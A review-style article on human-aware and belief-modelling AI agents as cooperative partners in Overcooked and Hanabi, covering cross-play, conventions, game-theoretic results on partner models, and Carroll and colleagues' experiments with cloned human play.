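# Human-aware and belief-modelling agents as partners for people in cooperative games

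## Cooperative games and two ways of modelling a partner

Human-aware agents and belief-modelling agents are artificial players designed to cooperate with people. A human-aware agent trains or plans using a model of how people play. A belief-modelling agent infers what its partner knows, believes or intends, and acts on that inference. Most of the evidence about them comes from the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, where players share one score. In these games, an agent that has practised only with copies of itself can do very well with another copy but poorly with a person. Both kinds of agent are attempts to reduce that difference.

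Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, or common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs succeed or fail together. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may be glad to let another car cross the lane, but not to let it stay in front. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give this driving example in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and class Hanabi and Overcooked as games of pure common interest. They also note that some problems, including trust and commitment, arise only when motives are mixed. An agent can therefore become an excellent Hanabi player without ever facing a partner who has a reason to mislead it.

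### Policies, strangers and conventions

A policy is a complete rule for acting that assigns a probability to each available action, given everything the agent has observed so far. A best response to a partner's policy is the policy that earns the most when paired with it.

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, so that learning adjusts both sides of the team together. Cross-play tests an agent with partners that were trained separately from it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual two-player measure. Let A and B be two separately trained teams, let A₁ and A₂ be the policies that team A uses in the first and second seat (and likewise for B), and let J be the average score of a pairing. Then the cross-play score is

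XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

If a team scores much higher in self-play than in cross-play, much of its skill depends on having trained together. Researchers usually create the unfamiliar partners for cross-play by running the same training code again from a different random starting point, so these partners are only mildly unfamiliar. Wolski and colleagues also varied the details of the code and found almost no further loss (4.85 points against 4.89), though this was for one algorithm in one game. People differ from a trained agent in many more ways than an agent from another training run does, so a good cross-play score is at best a hint of how well the agent will play with people.

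Separately trained agents often lack a common convention, which is a shared way of acting, or of reading actions, that works only if both partners follow it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a row of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. Copies of an agent that train together, a method called self-play, settle on an arbitrary lever and score 1 every time. Two strangers can only guess, and they earn 0.1 on average. If one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1, self-play still settles on one of the nine better levers, but strangers choosing among those nine would match one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both strangers can single out in advance, so a player who expects a stranger should pull it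 and score 0.9.

Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner from the first game. Hu and colleagues introduced the term in a narrower sense, in which independent designers agree on a learning method, train their agents separately and then pair them, whereas a human partner has made no such agreement. In the neighbouring field of ad hoc teamwork, the agent can usually learn about its teammate as they play.

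### Overcooked

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every time step, each player moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with the tile in front of them, with an effect that depends on the tile. Onions and dishes never run out. Carroll and colleagues count the points over 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups.

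Their five kitchens have become the standard ones, and each makes a different demand on the pair.

| Kitchen | Situation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Both cooks share one tight space, and either can do every job | Moving without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some of the jobs | Choosing roles that suit each cook's position |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel between opposite corners of the kitchen | Coordinating their movement so that neither blocks the other |
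| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, and the two cannot collide | Working out a joint strategy |
| Counter Circuit | Cooks can carry onions the long way round or pass them over a counter | Finding the less obvious plan of passing them across |

High scores in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination are thus evidence of different things, and an average over all five kitchens can hide the difference.

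Overcooked is normally fully observable: both players see the whole kitchen, including each other. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that neither player then has information the other lacks, so the two may not need to communicate. Each player still has to guess where the other is heading and how quickly they will get there. Gessler and colleagues made a new version of the game with a restricted field of view and hidden information about the recipe, so a player sometimes has to infer facts about the kitchen from the partner's actions.

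### Hanabi

Hanabi depends mostly on that kind of interpretation. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, seeing their partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

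- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. This costs one of eight hint tokens.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token, and the player draws a new card.
- *Play a card.* If the card comes next on its colour's stack, it stays there, and completing a stack returns a token. If it does not fit, the team loses the card and one of three lives.

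The game ends when the players complete all five stacks, lose their third life, or have each taken one last turn after the deck runs out. The top score is 25, with one point for each card on the stacks.

Researchers score a lost game in two ways. Under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, a team that loses its third life gets zero. Under partial scoring, it keeps a point for every card it played successfully, so a pair that fails after 18 good plays scores 18 instead of 0. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), who proposed the game as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that much of the earlier research used partial scores. The choice can change an average substantially. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, replayed 1,055 completed two-player games from the public site hanab.live, some of which included bots, and found that 292 had ended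 with the loss of the third life. An agent that gambles with its last life looks much better under partial scoring, and two published averages are comparable only if the researchers scored lost games the same way.

Hints alone cannot get a team to a score of 25. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a player points to a single red card in a partner's hand without giving its rank, the partner can reason that there was little point in mentioning the card unless it was playable, and play it. Bard and colleagues say that even beginners do this in their first game.

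Experienced players also rely on conventions learned from one another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes the system of conventions that the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Agents that train together develop conventions too, and these can be far from anything a person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

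### Predicting actions and inferring beliefs

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may be about its next action or the goals, plans and beliefs behind that action.

Human-aware agents in the Overcooked experiments use a model of what the partner will do. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which learns to imitate recorded play by predicting the player's next action. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in each kitchen and fitted a neural network that takes in the state of the game and returns a probability for each of the six actions. They then kept this clone fixed and trained an agent to score as highly as possible beside it, in other words to find a best response to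 the clone. For testing, they trained a second clone on separate recordings to serve as a human proxy, a program trained on human play that stands in for people during tests. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides human proxies for Hanabi.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how a model of human behaviour can help an agent. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while a second pot still needs an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the pair would do best if the person fetched the onion and the agent served the soup. But people tend to take what is nearby, so this person will probably pick up a dish. An agent that expects the person to make the best move will also head for a dish, and nobody will fetch the onion. An agent with a decent model of human habits could fetch the onion itself, without knowing why people reach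 for the nearest dish.

Belief-modelling agents need something like an explanation of why their partner acts as it does. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others and using these to predict their behaviour. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars, cannot see the crossing, and infers from the other drivers' behaviour that somebody is walking across. In Hanabi, a belief-modelling agent uses its partner's choice of one hint over the others available to infer what the partner has seen or wants it to do.

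The two approaches overlap because a model of beliefs or goals is usually used to predict actions as well. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human-robot interaction (HRI) in simulated driving, contrasts the two. Its black-box model learns directly from data how a human driver responds. Its theory-of-mind model assumes that the driver has a few aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding a crash. It estimates from past driving how much weight each aim carries, then uses those weights to predict what the driver will do next.

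Cloning requires very few assumptions about people, but a clone's predictions can be very inaccurate in situations its recordings do not cover, and an agent with an unfamiliar style of play will keep creating such situations. A model of aims and beliefs can still predict well in those situations if its assumptions about how people decide are roughly right. Swamy and colleagues expect those assumptions to be wrong to some degree in any real use.

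A third kind of agent adapts to its partners even though its designers gave it no partner model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a memory to play Overcooked beside partners who were quick at some jobs and slow at others, using only the shared score as a training signal. The researchers could read the partner's speed at each job from the network's memory, most accurately when the agent could decide which job the partner did. This makes ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributed, harder to interpret. If an agent plays just as well without its belief-reasoning component, the rest of the network may have learned to do what that component did.

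None of the three approaches is specific to one game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents an Overcooked agent that infers its partner's intent during play and switches to whichever of several prepared best responses fits it. In Hanabi, FireFlower, a hand-written program described by Bard and colleagues, chooses its move partly by estimating how likely each of its partner's replies is. But the games reward different skills. An Overcooked player can see the whole kitchen and can do fairly well by predicting movement and timing accurately. A Hanabi player holds cards that only the partner can see, and the partner's choices are evidence about those cards, so a player who ignores the reasons behind a hint loses information.

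Albrecht and Stone observe that methods which predict actions from observed actions mostly work the same whether the agents' goals agree or conflict, whereas inferences about intentions and beliefs can depend heavily on whether the goals agree. For example, the hint about the single red card is an invitation to play it only because both players want the same score. The hint would be no reason to play the card if it came from someone who stood to gain by the partner's mistake.

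## What theory predicts when an agent's model of its partner is wrong or right

Any agent that plays with others acts on some expectation about them, even if its designers never gave it a partner model. A self-play agent has trained only with copies of itself, so it acts as though a new partner will play like a copy. Carroll and colleagues treat this as equivalent to using a bad model of the person. They use two small games to explain why the error does little harm in a game like chess but a lot in a cooperative cooking game.

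### Mistakes in zero-sum and common-interest games

In both games, the agent goes left or right, and then a person chooses left or right. In the zero-sum version, the person wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right and expects a payoff of 3, because a competent opponent would then go left. If the person goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

In the common-interest version, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it expects the person to then choose the outcome worth 8 on that branch. The person makes a mistake, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

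The zero-sum half of this argument holds for every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose an agent picks the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, v. No opponent can push the agent below v, and an opponent's errors can only help it. MacQueen and Wright (2023) connect this to self-play in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player games where the payoffs add up to a constant, every equilibrium strategy also has the highest worst-case payoff, so self-play that reaches an equilibrium produces an agent that is guaranteed at least v, even against opponents it didn't train with.

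MacQueen and Wright measure how far a strategy falls short of this with a quantity they call vulnerability. It is the payoff the agent gets with its training partner minus the payoff it gets with the worst partner it might meet:

Vul(s) = u(s) − min u(s₁, s₂′),

where s is the pair of strategies from training, s₁ is the agent's own part of it, and the minimum runs over the strategies s₂′ that a new partner might use. For an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game the vulnerability is 0. In Carroll and colleagues' common-interest game it is 8 − 1 = 7.

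This is a worst case, and an agent without a guarantee may still do well. MacQueen and Wright mention that self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, which the two-player theorem does not cover. How much a self-play agent loses with people depends on how often they do something it did not predict, and only experiments can measure that.

### Equally good conventions

A pair can also fail when neither player makes a mistake, as with the ten levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that have to swerve left or right to avoid each other. When robots trained in separate self-play runs are paired, they crash half the time.

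Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. They can have several equilibria, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that these are interchangeable, so neither player loses anything if they follow different ones. In the swerving game, players who follow different equilibria collide.

More self-play does not help either. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explains that once a cooperative pair has found an equilibrium, neither player has a reason to try a different one alone. The agent therefore gets no practice with the alternatives.

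People often get around the problem by using shared background knowledge. Hu and colleagues recall the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. Some places stand out to both of them, and game theorists call these focal points. A language model also has a lot of background knowledge, so one might expect it to find focal points too.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing anything by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The pair earns 10 if both players follow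 the same convention, either "on means cat" or "on means dog". Removing the wall earns them 5 and needs no convention.

If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. That beats the safe option's 5 only if q is above 3/4. For two strangers with no convention, q is 1/2, so signalling averages 0.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be playing with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models still averaged well below 5 over ten games per pairing. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither convention was better than the other but chose "on means cat" as the usual reading, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did remove the wall. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus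 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Hayler and colleagues say that the models may reason badly about what their partner believes, or may fail to detect that they share no convention with it, and that the game alone cannot distinguish these causes. Either way, an agent can understand the rules perfectly and still be much too confident about its partner.

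To deal with a partner's mistakes, an agent needs to know how often and where people make them, but to deal with mismatched conventions it needs to know which convention the partner follows or find a plan that works without one. Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method for Hanabi agents, looks for a plan that works without a convention.

### What a correct model is worth

The value of a partner model is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose an agent can choose a risky plan that pays both players 8 if the person plays their part and 1 if they do not, or a safe plan that pays both players 4 whatever the person does. If the person plays their part with probability p, the risky plan earns

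8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p

on average. This equals 4 when p = 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, the safe plan is better.

A self-play agent has practised with copies of itself that always played their part, so it takes the risky plan. If its actual partner plays their part with probability 0.3, the agent earns 3.1 on average. An agent with a correct model of that partner takes the safe plan and earns 4.

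| Chance that the person plays their part | Risky plan earns | Safe plan earns | What a correct model adds for a self-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 4 | 0 |

A model of the partner helps an agent only when it changes the agent's decision. With a person who plays their part half the time, the self-play agent already makes the right choice, even though its assumptions about the person are badly wrong. Errors in a model likewise matter only when they change the decision. If the person actually plays their part with probability 0.3, an estimate of 0.1 does not reduce the expected payoff, but an estimate of 0.5 makes the agent choose the risky plan and reduces the expected payoff by 0.9.

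In this example, the person gains exactly as much from the agent's better model as the agent does, as in any common-interest game where the partner's policy is fixed. Let J(a, h) be the average payoff when the agent uses policy a and the person uses policy h, and let a* be a best response to h. By definition, J(a*, h) ≥ J(a, h) for every policy a. J is also the person's payoff, so no other agent policy would give the person a higher average payoff.

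The guarantee holds only on average, so a single game can still turn out badly. It also covers only the game's score, and someone who hates being blocked in a corridor may prefer a partner with whom they score less.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, proved a related result in which all the players respond to what they know. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If only one combination of payoffs is Pareto-optimal once the players have some extra information, then an equilibrium achieves those payoffs, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Common-interest games always meet this condition, because the players rank every outcome in the same order. But the theorem only shows that a good equilibrium exists, so two strangers with excellent information can still fail to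 coordinate on it, for example by picking different levers.

### Partners who adapt and models that are wrong

The fixed-partner guarantee can fail if the person learns. With the same two plans, suppose the person plays their part in the risky plan 30% of the time at first, but 90% of the time after watching the agent try it for five rounds. Over 20 rounds, an agent that assumes the person will never change plays safe throughout and earns 80. An agent that keeps to the risky plan earns 5 × 3.1 + 15 × 7.3 = 125. The first agent's model accurately describes the person at the start, but because the agent relies on it, both players earn less than they would have with the risky plan.

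This does not strictly contradict the proof. If the policy h includes how the person reacts to what has happened so far, a best response to h would take the person's learning into account, and the guarantee would hold again. But it is hard to find out how a particular partner learns.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that no agent can always learn to cooperate with an adaptive partner during play. In the paper's first example, Alice and Bob earn 2 if they match on either of two actions and 0 if they do not, and Bob also has a safe action that always earns 1. One possible Bob starts with the first action and switches to the safe one for good if Alice ever plays the second. Another starts with the second and switches for good if she ever plays the first. Alice could earn 2 per round with either Bob, but whichever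 action she plays first would make one of them switch permanently. If she doesn't know which Bob she has, the best she can do is choose by coin toss, for an average of 1.5.

Loftin and Oliehoek argue that such an unforgiving partner is plausible, because someone could reasonably fall back on a safe strategy when their partner does not act as expected. A cook who tries passing onions over the counter, gets no response and never tries again behaves in much the same way.

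Their main theorem concerns more forgiving partners, with whom Alice can always recover: if she commits to one action for good, her long-run average does not depend on what she did before. Even then, in a game with N ≥ 3 actions that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, every learning method has some partner that leaves it short of the best fixed action. The shortfall can come arbitrarily close to at least

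½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

per round, which is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. The partner achieves this by continually lengthening the time for which Alice has to stick with an action before she can see what it is worth.

A milder form of this delay occurs with fictitious play, an ordinary learning rule in which a player responds to how often the partner has chosen each action so far. If Bob learns this way and Alice has played one action for 100 rounds, she has to play the other for more than 100 rounds before he follows her.

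The theorem implies that nobody can design an agent to suit every possible partner, so designers have to assume something about how people adapt. I would not read it as a forecast that agents will fail with people who learn, because the partner in the theorem, unlike people, is built to defeat one particular learning method.

If an agent's model of its partner is wrong, but its payoff estimate for every policy is off by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε by relying on it. The estimate can be ε too high for the policy the agent picks and ε too low for the best one. This bound is small only if the model is accurate for every policy the agent might choose, including policies that lead to situations absent from the recordings. Training also tends to favour policies whose payoff the model overestimates, since those look good to the agent.

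A wrong human model can be worse than none. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program one clone of human play and tested it with another, the program sometimes got stuck in loops. Whether a human model helps simple agents that plan or train with it depends on whether the model is less wrong, in the situations that affect decisions, than assuming the partner is a copy of the agent.

### The same predictor when payoffs differ

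The guarantee also depends on the two players having the same payoff. The table below gives example payoffs for three well-known games where the players' payoffs differ, with the agent's payoff first. "Cooperating" means hunting the stag in the stag hunt and yielding in Chicken.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the agent cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
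| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates, and suppose the agent knows q and plays a best response.

**Stag hunt.** Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the agent earns 4q on average from hunting the stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it should hunt the stag when q is above 3/4. When the partner is sure to hunt the stag, an agent that predicts this correctly does the same, and both players get 4. An agent that wrongly expected the partner to hunt hare would hunt hare too, leaving the partner with nothing. But accurate prediction does not always help the partner. If q is 1/2, the agent does better by hunting hare, and the partner averages 1.5. If the agent hunted the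 stag anyway, it would average only 2, but the partner would average 3.5.

Dafoe and colleagues observe that players in a stag hunt need to know each other's intentions as well as each other's payoffs, since both outcomes in which the players make the same choice are equilibria. An announcement can reveal a player's intentions, because a player who says "stag" and is believed then does best by hunting the stag.

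**Prisoner's dilemma.** If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so q doesn't affect what the agent does in a single game. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that no improvement in understanding or communication would help. The players need some way to make a binding promise, such as to cooperate if and only if the other does.

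When a game is repeated, predicting a partner's behaviour matters because a player may cooperate now to encourage cooperation in later rounds. But deeper reasoning can then undermine cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, and know that the other knows, and so on through enough levels, each can reason backwards from defecting in the final round to defecting at once. Dafoe and colleagues note that players who reason through fewer levels may keep cooperating.

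In **Chicken**, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to yield. If the partner yields with probability q, the agent earns 4q by daring and 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q by yielding, so it does better by daring when q is above 1/2. An agent that is certain the partner will yield therefore dares. It gets 4 instead of 3, while the partner gets 1 instead of 3, and the joint payoff falls from 6 to 5. The agent's model is correct and it plays a best response to a fixed policy, but the partner would have been better off with an agent that could not predict them and yielded to be safe.

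The predictor can lose out too if the partner knows about the predictions. Suppose the agent predicts the partner's move correctly with probability r and acts on its prediction. In the same game of Chicken, a partner who yields gets r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r. A partner who dares gets 4r, because the agent yields when it correctly predicts the dare. Daring is better whenever r is above 1/2, so a partner who knows that the agent predicts better than chance should dare. With perfect prediction, the agent then gets 1 and the partner gets 4.

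Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, report that a perfect predictor can do worse than its opponent in six of the two-player, two-option games, including Chicken. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* calls this effect the paradox of omniscience. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe a similar case in which moving first is an advantage and the second player does worse for having seen the first player's move.

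However, known predictions can also support cooperation. Brams and Kilgour examined the 57 such games in which no outcome is best for both players. In eight of them, a sufficiently accurate predictor makes an otherwise unstable cooperative outcome stable. In one of these eight, the partner has an option that is better for them whatever the predictor does. When the predictor is right, the partner gets 2 and the predictor 3 if the partner takes this option, and 3 and 4 if the partner gives it up. If the predictor is right with probability r, the partner averages 4 − 2r by taking the option and 1 + 2r by giving it up. When r is above 3/4, the partner does better by giving it up, and both players can gain.

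This depends on the partner knowing how accurate the predictor is and expecting it to act on its predictions. That may be reasonable for someone who has played against an agent many times, but a person meeting it for the first time has little evidence about either.

There is no general rule for whether a better partner model helps or hurts the partner in mixed-motive games. Bassan and colleagues prove that the common-interest result does not carry over in general. For any range of possible payoffs in which the players disagree about the best outcome, some game with that range has a player who prefers less information.

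Dafoe and colleagues argue that when players' interests coincide and they can communicate, they can easily share what they know, since neither has a reason to lie. When interests partly conflict, each has to consider whether the other is bluffing, and knowledge of another player's weaknesses is as useful for threatening them as for helping them. Even so, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that widespread gains in cooperative skill will do more good than harm, partly because improvements in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them.

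Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) add in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent in a mixed-motive game must work out whom it can trust. It should return the cooperation of well-disposed strangers without letting others exploit it.

### Predictions for the experiments

If the payoff argument is right, self-play agents should score much lower with people than with copies of themselves. The drop should be greatest where a plan fails unless the partner does one particular thing, and smallest where either player can carry on alone.

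An agent trained with a model of human play should do better, and its advantage should shrink as the model gets worse at predicting the people the agent meets. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may instead come from practising with an erratic model, which exposes the agent to more situations. In that case, partners who are varied but not especially human should train the agent equally well.

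Pairing a self-play agent with human experts can help show whether it plays badly with people mainly because they make mistakes or because they follow different conventions. Experts make few mistakes, so if mistakes are the main problem, the agent should play well with them. If conventions are the main problem, it should also play badly with experts and with skilled agents from other training runs.

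If people adapt to an agent by learning its habits, a self-play agent's scores should rise as the same person plays with it repeatedly, and the human-aware agent's early lead should shrink. An experiment in which each person plays only one short game would not show this.

In mixed-motive games, a better model of a fixed partner should raise the agent's own payoff or leave it unchanged, but the partner's payoff may rise or fall. Researchers can check this only if they report the two payoffs separately, which is impossible in games with a single shared score.

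## Overcooked experiments: agents trained on a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test whether an agent plays better with people after training with a model of human play instead of copies of itself. Later researchers still trained agents with a model of human play, but they changed the model because a clone trained on a few recorded games didn't play much like the people the agent would be partnered with.

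### Training with a clone

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each recorded game lasted about 1,200 time steps. The researchers discarded games that stopped early and games in which the pair scored less than one person could have scored alone. That left 12 games for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each of the other kitchens. They divided each kitchen's games at random between the practice clone and the human proxy.

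Because this is very little data for a neural network, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen instead of the whole map, such as where the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest finished soup were relative to the player. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three time steps in the same position. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

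Carroll and colleagues trained the human-aware agent in a simulation that treated the clone as part of the environment. At each time step, the simulation draws an action from the clone's probabilities, combines it with the agent's action and computes the result. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and the training program makes the ones that led to higher scores more likely.

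A competent clone can earn points alone, and in most kitchens, agents that trained with one from the start learned to let it do the cooking. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself so that it had to learn to cook, and then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, they began the replacement after 500,000 time steps and completed it after 3 million. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

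### Scores with the human proxy

The researchers compared this agent with a self-play agent, the clone itself and an agent from population-based training. In population-based training, several agents (here three) practise with one another, and the training program regularly replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best and slightly changes the copy's training settings.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their training partners, but they struggled to match the clone's score when paired with the proxy. The human-aware agent scored much higher with the proxy than either of them.

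A low score with the proxy could mean only that the proxy plays badly. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself and used its score as a "gold standard" for a well-prepared partner. It scored less with the proxy than two self-play agents do together, so the proxy's weaknesses did lower the score. But it scored far more than the self-play agent did with the same proxy, and that difference came from the self-play agent's lack of preparation. The human-aware agent scored between the self-play agent and the gold standard. It fell short of the gold standard because it had trained with a clone that differed somewhat from the proxy.

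Carroll and colleagues ran a similar comparison with planning programs, which search for a good sequence of moves instead of learning from practice. Planning took so much computation that they could do this in only two kitchens. One planner worked out the best plan for both cooks and revised it after every move. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play learners had, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because its plans depended on the partner moving without delay. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy scored much higher with the proxy.

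The planner that relied on the clone got stuck in loops, which often left it with little or no score. These loops were partly a result of the set-up. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made every player always take its most probable action, so no random move could break a loop. The learning agent had practised with a clone that acted partly at random, and it coped with the same mismatch between clone and proxy.

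### The study with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each played in all five kitchens with only one of the three trained agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across the kitchens, the differences between agents were statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), as were the human-aware agent's leads over self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person and the human-aware agent scored significantly more than two people playing together.

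These figures exclude 41 games because many participants had spent a game watching the agent or getting in its way, perhaps to see how it would fail. When the researchers included those games, the agent's lead over population-based training remained significant, but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The evidence that the agent outperforms self-play is therefore good for participants who were trying to score, but weaker for participants as a whole.

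The human-aware agent's advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agent always carried its soup to the serving area by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. A person can notice this and step aside, but the proxy never learns to. Adaptation helps self-play agents most because they have the oddest habits. The human-aware agent also cannot learn to use a partner's adaptation, because it trains with a clone that does not adapt.

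Later studies confirm that people change how they play, but not that self-play agents benefit most from this. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games of Overcooked, while pairs of a person and an agent kept roughly the same score. The people playing with agents still adapted, tending to take on the deliveries and leave the onions to the agent.

Two other factors probably contributed to the smaller advantage. The clone was a better model of the proxy than of real people, since both had learned from similar recordings. Carroll and colleagues also improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the agents that played with the proxy differed slightly from those that played with people.

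In theory, a human model helps less as it gets less accurate, and the results across kitchens fit this prediction. Carroll and colleagues attribute the human-aware agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clones for those kitchens, which were very poor models of people. Across all the games with people, however, the clones predicted the participants' actions far better than the self-play agents' policies did.

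Some differences in behaviour were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it would wait for the person to collect a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually stuck to one direction for a given part of the job and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The human-aware agent stuck to the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect a soup, but when carrying onions it tended to go whichever way suited the person.

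The clone may have helped because it was erratic, not because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it had not solved the problem. But a population of three agents offers little variety, and Gessler and colleagues later attributed most coordination failures in Overcooked to situations the agents had not met in training.

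### What a clone leaves out

A single clone has to represent every player in the recordings it was trained on. Suppose half the players always go clockwise around a ring and half always go anticlockwise. A clone whose only input is the current state may give each direction a probability of one half and keep switching direction, which none of the players did.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, compared Carroll and colleagues' clones with the original human recordings. For each game, they measured what share of the onions a player put in the pots and what share of the soups that player delivered. The clones' shares covered only a narrow part of the human range. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes clones that stood in one place most of the time.

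One way to improve a clone is to start its training from a better network. The usual method starts with a network that acts more or less at random, so the clone has to learn both how to cook and how people cook from its few recordings. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, started instead with the network of a self-play agent that had practised in a huge variety of kitchens. It could already cook, so it only had to learn from the recordings how people differ from a near-perfect player.

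Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person, a program partly fitted to real human play. They trained the clones on its games in some kitchens and tested them in five new ones, giving them the full map instead of hand-picked facts. The ordinary clone never delivered a soup, but it predicted the simulated person's actions about as accurately as the improved clones did, because people wait in more than half of all time steps and the clone had learned to predict waiting. A clone can therefore match better ones on prediction accuracy and still be useless as a training partner.

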